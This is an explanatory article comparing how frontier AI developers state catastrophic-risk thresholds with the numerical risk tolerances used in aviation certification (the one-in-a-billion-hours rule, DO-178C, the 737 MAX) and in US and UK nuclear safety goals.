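# Numerical risk tolerances and outside ratings of how AI developers manage catastrophic risk

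## Risk tolerance and the demand that AI developers state one

A risk tolerance is the most risk an organisation will accept, stated in full as a probability of harm of a given severity over a given period. Some industries whose accidents can kill many people at once use such figures. Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. In nuclear power, as Behrens and Özcan describe in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, the US regulator wants each reactor's chance of failure to be below one in 10,000 per year. The operator has to show that each reactor meets that figure.

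The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they identify, assess and limit catastrophic risk from those models. The frameworks take much of their vocabulary from older industries, including terms such as "threshold", "residual risk" and "safety case", but mostly lack the numbers those industries attach to them. Safety engineers, AI researchers and outside raters disagree about how much that matters, and several governments have written laws that rely on the frameworks.

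### Tolerance, threshold and capability threshold

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two standard meanings of "risk". In the general management standard ISO 31000, risk means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. In ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is about safety, it means the probability and severity of harm to people. Safety frameworks deal with risk in the second sense.

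A statement of risk tolerance has to include severity because one probability can describe very different hazards. A hazard that kills 8,000 people a year, scattered across a world of eight billion, gives each person a one-in-a-million annual chance of dying from it. An event with a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing everybody gives each person the same risk, but hardly anyone would call the two equivalent. Risk analysts distinguish individual risk (one person's annual chance of death) from societal risk (the chance of an event with many deaths). Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace the distinction to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis.

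A household example shows how the other terms differ. A couple with a small child buy a house with a pond. They will accept at most a one-in-a-million chance per year that the child drowns in it, which is their risk tolerance. They also agree to drain the pond if their estimate of that chance exceeds half that figure. This is a risk threshold, a level of estimated risk at which a decision changes. But few parents can estimate such a number, so the couple also agree to put up a fence once the child can open the back door, which they can check. This is a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards and stands in for a direct measure of risk.

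The door rule is easy to apply and may well be sensible. Whether it keeps the risk under one in a million depends on other things, such as how good the fence is and how often somebody leaves the door open. If the couple never settled on a figure, they can't check whether the rule keeps the risk low enough.

Usage in the field is looser than this. Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, follow Starr in defining a tolerance as the amount of risk a society or individual will withstand, and a threshold as the level above which someone must act. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a tolerance as the level of risk an organisation is willing to accept, and allow thresholds to be qualitative. On that reading, a company can express its tolerance in words rather than numbers.

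### From Bletchley to Seoul

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published safety policies for it, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison first issued in August 2024, found capability thresholds in every policy it covered, for abilities such as helping someone develop a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research.

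The mechanism is an if-then rule. The developer tests a model for the dangerous ability. If the model comes close to the threshold, the developer tightens security around its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and adds safeguards to the version available to users.

The next summit, in Seoul, turned the practice of a few companies into something like an industry norm. On 21 May 2024 the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, "frontier" meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a framework in time for the following summit, in Paris that month.

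In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in the document archive AGORA, the companies undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They would explain how they had chosen the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. They would continue developing or deploying a model only if they assessed the residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, as below the thresholds. If no safeguard could bring the risk below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy the model at all.

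A safety engineer reads "intolerable" as a technical term. Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", which leaves open how much risk is tolerable. Developers can keep their Seoul commitments without stating a probability, because a note at the end of the text allows them to define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment context or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. Each company makes that assessment itself.

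At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Eleven months later, Khlaaf and Myers West wrote that no global effort had yet produced an agreed risk tolerance for AI.

### The quarrel with system safety

The demand for a number stems from an older complaint that AI safety research was reinventing an existing discipline, system safety. System safety treats accidents as failures of a whole system of people, machines and organisations. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, is one of its pioneers. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2024) asks engineers to enforce limits on how the whole system behaves instead of concentrating on making components more reliable.

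Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applied seven of Leveson's lessons to AI, starting with the claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Two examples from Dobbe (2025), *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, illustrate the claim. A facial recognition system can work flawlessly for someone who uses it to persecute people. Weather models make mistakes, but aviation copes with them because pilots train for sudden changes and fresh measurements correct the forecast. The 2025 paper replies to the first *International AI Safety Report*, whose glossary defined the safety of an AI system largely as the avoidance of harmful outputs, which Dobbe considers a property of a component.

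Accident reports lend the complaint some support. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), in circulation since 2020, compares categories from a much-cited 2016 agenda for AI safety research with real failures. One was the death of a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit her. The car's software had failed to identify her, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that Uber's managers could review their drivers' behavior but rarely did. They named the company's inadequate safety culture as the cause, which a taxonomy of failures inside a model would not cover.

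Khlaaf and Myers West make the harsher charge of "safety revisionism", that AI developers took the terms of safety engineering and changed their meaning. Their best example is the safety case. In established practice, this is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one setting, where "acceptably" refers to a threshold set beforehand. Google DeepMind's framework, as they read it, reverses this order by using the safety case to help set the threshold. They contrast it with Safety Integrity Levels, a grading scheme for safety functions in which the top grade allows a function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it has to act. A promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" includes no such figure, and "catastrophe" has no agreed meaning.

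Critics also object that AI developers who set their own thresholds both estimate the risk and decide how much of it is acceptable. In Starr's account, technologists in a democracy only estimate the risk, and the public and its representatives decide how much of it to accept. Behrens and Özcan found the same division of labour in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, where government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies have to prove they meet it.

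The AI side has granted much of this. Ziosi and colleagues, a group that includes several AI safety researchers, write that emerging safety practices for frontier AI are often inconsistent with established risk management and may even undermine it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) bases its account of how people could lose control of AI systems on Leveson's accident model and hazard analysis method. The post *Engineering a safer world* on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, recommends her book of the same name. The second *International AI Safety Report*, which had Dobbe as one of its informal reviewers, lists system safety analysis, safety cases and probabilistic risk assessment among its methods.

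The borrowing is selective, though. The same report illustrates layered safeguards with a "Swiss cheese" diagram, in which each slice covers the holes in the next. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) count the Swiss cheese model among the older ideas that safety science has moved beyond, because it assumes failures are random.

The two camps have barely moved on how to view catastrophic risk from AI. Kroll and colleagues reject the framing of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, and Khlaaf and Myers West call the dangerous capabilities in the frameworks speculative, though those capabilities are the reason the frameworks exist. The charge of speculation has become harder to defend in some cases. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons.

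It is also unclear how a developer could fully satisfy the critics. Safety engineers assess a system in its context of use. A regulator, for example, certifies a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. But a general-purpose model has no single context. Dobbe therefore calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron and recommends simpler, purpose-built systems for many safety-critical jobs, advice that companies selling general-purpose models were unlikely to follow.

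### Two ways to test the borrowing

If developers have adopted the vocabulary of risk management, one way for outsiders to tell whether they also practice it is to look for an explicit risk tolerance. "Threshold" and "residual risk" are comparative terms, so they need a stated amount of acceptable risk to compare with. A published figure would also give the public a specific level of risk to object to and the developer a standard it could fail to meet.

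But a numerical risk estimate can be misleading. Kroll and colleagues describe how organisations multiply together the failure probabilities of single components, often based on the manufacturer's own assertions, and get a result so small that they stop worrying. If three safeguards each fail once in a hundred attempts and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million attempts. But if a single trick defeats all three, the true figure is close to one in a hundred, and the multiplication would not reveal this.

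People can also adjust an estimate until it suits them. Kroll and colleagues recount that Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test showing that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio. The department responded by changing core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

Some critics don't want a number at all. Leveson's third lesson, in Dobbe's 2022 chapter, is that there may be better ways than probabilistic risk analysis to understand and communicate risk. Dobbe prefers explicit safety constraints, and fail-safes for when the model errs. This is mostly an objection to the method of estimation, and a society could still decide how much risk it will accept while doubting that anyone can calculate it. But the objection does make the absence of a probability weaker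 evidence of bad faith than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest, though a developer with neither a figure nor enforced constraints has less of an excuse.

The other way is an outside rating. Groups such as SaferAI, a nonprofit, read what companies publish and score how complete and developed their risk management is. A rater can spot a missing step or a vague trigger, and can compare companies without their permission. But a rater mainly sees documents, which may not reflect practice. Uber, for example, had oversight of its test drivers on paper. Kroll and colleagues warn of symbolic compliance and of organisations that treat risk management as an end in itself, regardless of its effect on risk. A company that writes for the rater's checklist could raise its score without changing any of its decisions.

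### The position in early 2026

Bengio and colleagues published the second *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They found that safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically do not use explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Most of the 12 frameworks they surveyed sort models into tiers with names like "high" and "critical". Cohere grades the likelihood and severity of harm, which are the right quantities, but uses a scale from low to very high instead of numbers. xAI and the start-up Magic use numerical scores on capability tests, which measure what a model can do but not how likely anyone is to be harmed.

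Companies often set risk tolerances implicitly, through their policies and practices. Some describe theirs in terms of marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what would exist without it. Marginal risk is much easier to keep small than total risk when competitors have already released something similar.

The frameworks have had some effect on decisions. In 2025 several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a capability threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. The if-then rule worked as designed in these cases, which counts against the view that the borrowed language has no practical effect. It is much harder for outsiders to establish how much risk remained after the safeguards were applied, and whether that amount was acceptable. Bengio and colleagues report that external assessments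 of whether companies follow their own frameworks remain limited, that no standardised external audits exist, and that there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

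## Aviation: one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Airliners must meet the best-known numerical limit in safety engineering. A failure that would kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft, should happen on average no more than once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). The limit accompanies section 25.1309 of the rules for large aeroplanes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) maintain closely matching versions of these rules.

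Under the rule, a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. The billion-hour figure comes from guidance on how manufacturers can show that they comply, not from the rule itself. In the US, that guidance is the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). It is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another method.

A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all braking, caused by one or more failures or errors. The manufacturer lists the possible failure conditions and sorts them into classes by severity. The class determines how often each condition is allowed to occur.

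| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, distress, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
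| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The probabilities are averages over the working life of all aircraft of one type. The FAA treats them as orders of magnitude, so a calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still count as extremely improbable. Manufacturers don't have to calculate probabilities for minor failure conditions.

### The origin of the figure

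The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British aviation authority estimated that serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, so their systems should cause a serious accident at most once in ten million hours.

That target was hard to use. As EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* explains in its notes on section 25.1309, nobody could tell whether an aircraft met it until they had analysed all the systems together. The British authority therefore assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share of the total:

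10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Only the accident rate is based on much historical data. The one-tenth share of accidents attributed to aircraft systems was a rough estimate, and EASA describes the figure of one hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft as an arbitrary assumption. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept the values since.

Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A single failure condition at the limit of one in a billion flight hours would be expected to occur 0.09 times in that period. This fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is that nobody anticipates the failure during the life of the whole fleet. But if the aircraft had a hundred such conditions, all at the limit, the fleet would be expected to suffer about nine catastrophes.

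The FAA keeps the figures because aircraft certified under the whole method, which includes them, have proved acceptably safe in service. It does not regard the figures as goals or forecasts for the accident rate. Its argument for keeping them is respectable given the number's casual origin, but it depends on having decades of past flights to examine.

### From component failures to the target

Engineers usually compare a design with the target by drawing a fault tree. They start from the catastrophe and work backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of failures that have to coincide, then add the probabilities of the combinations that would each be enough to cause the catastrophe. The probability that a reliable part has failed is roughly its hourly failure rate times the number of hours since it was last known to be working.

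In an FAA example, any of seven combinations of failures could cause a catastrophe on a 2.5-hour flight. In one combination, a part with a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour breaks during the flight, which has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. A second part, with a failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, must also have failed. Its failure can stay hidden for 1,000 hours, so the probability that it has already failed is up to 4 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 10⁻⁹ per flight. Adding the other six combinations brings the total to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, just under the limit of 10⁻⁹.

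The design still breaks the rule. Section 25.1309 has a separate limit of one in 1,000 on the probability of a hidden failure that would need only one more failure to cause a catastrophe, and the probability here is four in 1,000 (4 × 10⁻³). If mechanics checked the second part every 250 hours instead of every 1,000, the design would meet this limit, but it would still fail another requirement because some of the parts that back up a hidden failure break too often. The calculation therefore affects how often mechanics have to inspect a part.

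Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and the FAA leaves it to the manufacturer to show that they are. Failures it can't show to be independent count as a single failure. A single failure must not cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions for failures that are physically implausible or need extremely rare conditions. Engineers therefore search for shared causes, such as a burst tyre that could cut two hydraulic lines in the same compartment.

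The FAA also warns that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and that an analysis is only as accurate as its assumptions, data and techniques. This warning partly addresses the complaint by Kroll and colleagues that tiny probabilities lull people into complacency, though engineers may not heed it.

### What testing cannot show

A manufacturer might hope to skip the fault tree and simply run the system until everybody is satisfied. Suppose failures occur at random at a constant hourly rate λ. The chance of getting through T hours without one is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, the manufacturer needs a failure-free run so long that a system with a rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

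e^(−T × 10⁻⁹) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

That is about 340,000 years of continuous operation for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

For hardware, engineers get around this problem with a fault tree, which combines the measured failure rates of parts that break once in 100,000 or a million hours. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that software has no equivalent method. They used a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, and calculated that 10,000 copies of a system that just met it would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

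They then looked at models that extrapolate a program's reliability from its improvement as programmers fix bugs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes. But the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take hundreds of thousands of years.

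Redundant software tends to fail more often than it would if its versions failed independently, because programmers tend to find the same things difficult. Several teams write their own versions of a program from the same specification, and the system goes with the majority. If each of three versions failed once in a million runs, and the failures were independent, two or more would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicted.

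Three particular software versions might still be independent enough, but a tester would have to measure how often they fail together to establish that. At the required level of reliability, this takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli point out that even after a hundred years without a joint failure, the system could still be a few hundred times less reliable than the independence assumption implies.

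They saw two unappealing options: accept a lower reliability target, or stop trying to establish the reliability of such software by experiment. They expected major disasters to become more frequent unless methods changed greatly. In airline travel, fatal accidents instead became rarer over the following decades, even as software did more of the flying.

### Levels of rigour for software

When the FAA certifies simple equipment, it accepts exhaustive testing. It considers such testing impossible or impractical for complex systems, because nobody can list all the states they might get into. For these systems, it lets manufacturers use "development assurance" instead, a planned effort to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The effort has to be more rigorous when a malfunction could have worse consequences.

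The usual standard for airborne software, DO-178C, has five levels. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, and Level E is for software with no effect on safety. A Level A project must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for a Level D project. At Level A, developers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement, and people who didn't write the code must do much of the checking.

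The testing also gets stricter. For example, a line of code might deploy the spoilers (wing panels that help slow the aircraft) when the wheels are turning and the thrust levers are at idle. A Level C team has to run that line at least once, while a Level A team has to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

Meeting Level A does not show that a program has a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, and DO-178C does not let engineers convert a software level into a probability for the fault tree. It also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements taken during development. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the reason, which is that existing methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed".

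The billion-hour figure therefore applies in practice mostly to hardware failures, because the FAA provides it for hazards that are "statistically controllable". For software mistakes, regulators rely on the quality of the development process. If Butler and Finelli are right, no experiment could show how much a given process contributes to reliability this high. The evidence for the software levels is mostly the good record of aircraft whose software was developed this way.

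### The dispute over failure probabilities

Leveson, the system safety pioneer, considers it a mistake to talk about a failure probability for software at all. Hardware fails at random because it wears out or breaks, but software doesn't wear out, and any error in it has been there from the start. More importantly, she argues in her book *Engineering a Safer World* that most accidents involving software stem from flawed requirements, where the software does what the engineers specified but the specified behavior is unsafe.

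In Warsaw in 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in a crosswind, touching down on one main wheel first. The software was designed to block the spoilers and reverse thrust until it detected that the aircraft was on the ground, which took about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. The software had worked as specified, so a reliability figure for the code would not have reflected the danger.

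Butler and Finelli give the usual reply, that software failures have a probability because the program's inputs are unpredictable. They accept that the program itself is either correct or incorrect, and that in this sense software reliability is meaningless. But a bug that appears only when a pilot changes mode while the aircraft passes through a certain altitude will appear as often as pilots do that, and this frequency is a valid probability.

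Defenders of such probabilities make limited claims for them. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming is "relatively modest". By the same formula, about 30,000 failure-free trials would support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 uses, provided that the trials resemble real use. Some industries use such testing. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding level, though it also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

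The reply refutes the claim that software failure can't have a probability, but it answers Leveson's point about requirements less well. A tester who judged each output against the specification would have counted the Warsaw landing as a success. The tester could instead count every dangerous outcome as a failure, but the test conditions would then have to include the wet runway and the crosswind, which the specification's writers had not sufficiently allowed for. The dispute makes little difference to certification, since neither side thinks anyone can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for software.

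### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a numerical analysis can rest on a wrong assumption even when its arithmetic is correct. The aircraft had a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure that angle. False sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

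Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. It classified this failure condition as "major" in normal flight, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The permitted probability was therefore 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, ten thousand times higher than for a catastrophic condition. The ban on single failures also did not apply, so Boeing could rely on a single sensor.

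In September 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, reported that Boeing had checked its assumption about pilots' responses by activating only MCAS in a simulator. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the pilot's control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. The crews faced several alarms at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

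The assumption about how pilots respond to a failure can determine whether a sensor meets the safety limits. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, and pilots always cope. The failure then meets the limit for a major condition and never causes a crash. If one crew in ten doesn't cope, the same sensor, failing just as often, causes a crash every million hours, a thousand times the rate allowed for a catastrophic condition.

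The FAA's method makes this kind of error hard to catch, because the agency does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew mistakes. If specialists judge that pilots will recognise a warning and that the response won't overload them, analysts may assume that the pilots respond correctly. The FAA kept this approach in 2024 but, on instructions from Congress, added an emphasis on documenting how quickly pilots respond to failures.

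In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX would have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The FAA, which had already reminded pilots of the procedure for such an emergency, still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

### Carrying the method over to AI

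Aviation doesn't apply its one-in-a-billion figure to software, so critics who ask AI developers to meet it for theirs are asking for something aviation doesn't require. It is fairer to compare the whole arrangement. A public authority defines the severity classes that aircraft manufacturers work with. A manufacturer must show that no single failure leads to catastrophe, develop its software with a rigour that matches the stakes, and convince the regulator before the aircraft can carry passengers. An AI developer that only announced a tolerance of one in a billion would have adopted the easiest part of this arrangement.

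Most of the rest of aviation's approach is hard to transfer to AI. The British authority could start from a known accident rate, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Fault trees need components with measured failure rates. DO-178C assumes that somebody wrote each piece of code to meet a requirement. A large AI model instead consists of billions of numbers produced by training, and no engineer can say which requirement a particular number serves. Ziosi and colleagues say the use of system safety and reliability engineering for frontier AI is still "comparatively limited".

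The FAA excludes sabotage from the external events that manufacturers must analyse under section 25.1309, but AI safety frameworks largely concern people who want to cause harm. Littlewood's kind of estimate requires trials that resemble real use. An attacker searches for unusual inputs that make a safeguard fail and can reuse any that work, so a low failure rate on ordinary requests is weak evidence that the risk is low.

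Aviation has a precedent for regulating hazards whose probability can't be calculated. The FAA exempts much of the equipment for emergency evacuations from the probability rule because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probabilities. Manufacturers must instead include particular design features or demonstrate the equipment's reliability before the aircraft enters service.

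## Nuclear power: safety goals and limits of tolerable risk

The aviation rule limits how often equipment may fail. Nuclear regulators also limit the risk to people, in particular the chance that a reactor kills someone living nearby. The United States and Britain both published such figures in the 1980s, after years of argument about how safe a reactor has to be, but neither country made them conditions of an operating licence.

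### The American safety goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define it. For two decades the regulator relied on cautious design rules and never stated how much risk remained. In March 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Within two months, the expert committee that advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on reactor safety urged the agency to consider numerical goals, and a presidential commission later told the NRC to spell out its safety philosophy.

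Drafting the safety goals took seven years, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The advisory committee proposed a trial set of limits in 1980. The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, public interest groups and universities, published a draft for public comment in 1982, and began testing a revised version in 1983. The commissioners, whom the president appoints, issued the final policy statement in August 1986.

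It starts with two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives give "significant" a meaning:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
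- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Many industry commenters had wanted 1%. Guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts the two objectives to annual risks of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ per person, which implies annual background risks of about 1 in 2,000 for accidents and 1 in 500 for cancer.

To check a plant against these objectives, an analyst has to estimate how an accident would affect the neighbours' health, which depends on weather, evacuation and radiation doses. The NRC therefore also uses two targets that concern only the plant. Core damage, meaning severe damage to the fuel from overheating, should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (10⁻⁴). A large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before the people nearby can leave, should happen less than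 once in 100,000 reactor-years (10⁻⁵). NRC staff chose the second figure in 1997 so that a plant that met it would also meet the objective for prompt deaths. The two are consistent if a neighbour's chance of dying in such a release is at most 5%, since 10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The 1986 statement proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but this target failed because the statement didn't define how large a release had to be. NRC staff spent several years looking for a definition and gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to serve.

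The core damage target of one in 10,000 has a weaker status than Behrens and Özcan give it when they describe it as a standard every operator must show it meets. The commissioners left it out of the 1986 statement and brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". They also decided that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, even though a sample of plants appeared to do better than the health objectives required. Travers (2001), the NRC's most senior staff member, told the commissioners in a memo, *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, that the statement was "not a regulation" but influenced regulatory actions.

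The safety goals influence both the changes operators propose and the improvements the NRC can order. If a plant's estimated core damage frequency is above 10⁻⁴, the NRC expects its operator to propose only changes that lower the figure or leave it unchanged. The NRC can order an improvement that goes beyond adequate protection only if it would increase safety substantially and justify its cost, and staff use the core damage target to screen such proposals. Operators of plants with very low estimated risk can therefore expect fewer demands for improvements.

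### The British limits

Britain's figures grew out of planning inquiries. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the nuclear regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public could judge them. HSE did so in 1988, and twenty-four organisations and individuals had commented by July of that year (Hansard, 1988). A second inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point, then examined the document closely, and HSE published a revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, in 1992.

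HSE distinguishes accepting a risk, which means being prepared to take it more or less as it is, from tolerating it, which means living with it for some benefit while expecting somebody to keep it under review and reduce it where possible. This gives three zones. Above an upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefit. Below a lower level, it is broadly acceptable, and the regulator need not ask for more. Between the two, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

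HSE based its upper limit for workers on the highest risk that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted, which was about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. Members of the public have less choice about the risk, so HSE argued that their limit should be at least ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 per year. This happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lower level is 1 in a million per year, roughly the risk of electrocution at home, which hardly anybody changes their behaviour to avoid.

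HSE derived these figures from risks that people already run and a factor of ten that it chose by judgement. The Hinkley Point inspector, Michael Barnes, wanted a stricter limit for the public of 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for any large industrial plant but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, reasoning that they could meet it. The benchmark therefore partly reflects what engineers could achieve, as well as what the public would tolerate.

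The duty in the middle zone comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), HSE's successor in this field, notes that it protects both an employer's own staff and everyone else. An operator must pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If a modification would prevent an average of half a death over a station's remaining life, and preventing a death is valued at £2 million, an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would justify spending up to £1 million. Just below the upper limit, the operator might have to spend several times that. Near the bottom of the zone, it might not be worth spending anything. At the upper limit itself, HSE would disregard cost and insist on the basic standard, even if it put the employer out of business.

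ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, keeps the same values. It also has a measure for societal risk, the yearly chance of an accident at a site that eventually kills 100 or more people. This should be below 1 in 100,000, and ONR does not pursue the risk further if it is below 1 in 10 million. Inspectors use these figures to decide what to examine most closely. The framework has "no legal status", and the enforceable duty is still to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable.

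There is again a dispute over who should set the figures. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), by a taskforce that reported to the prime minister, attributed part of the high cost of nuclear projects to regulation. It recommended that the government itself define how much nuclear risk is tolerable, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*. The UK Government's response, also titled *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), promised an independent expert panel on how to interpret the framework. ONR's consultation closed in September, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gave December as the expected date for the final text.

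### Several figures of one in 10,000

The United States and Britain both use the figures 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, and secondary accounts often confuse one country's figures with the other's. The American 10⁻⁴ is the frequency of an accident inside a plant, while the British 10⁻⁴ is one person's risk of death.

| Figure | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US, 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | Core damage | Benchmark for the regulator |
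| US, 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year | Large early release | Benchmark for the regulator |
| US, 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year | Prompt death of an average person within a mile | Health objective |
| US, 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year | Fatal cancer in an average person within ten miles | Health objective |
| UK, 10⁻³ per year | Death of one worker | Upper limit |
| UK, 10⁻⁴ per year | Death of one member of the public | Upper limit |
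| UK, 10⁻⁵ per year | Death of one member of the public | 1992 benchmark for new nuclear stations |
| UK, 10⁻⁶ per year | Death of one worker or member of the public | Broadly acceptable below this |
| UK, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ per year | Accident at a site that kills 100 or more | Upper and lower levels |

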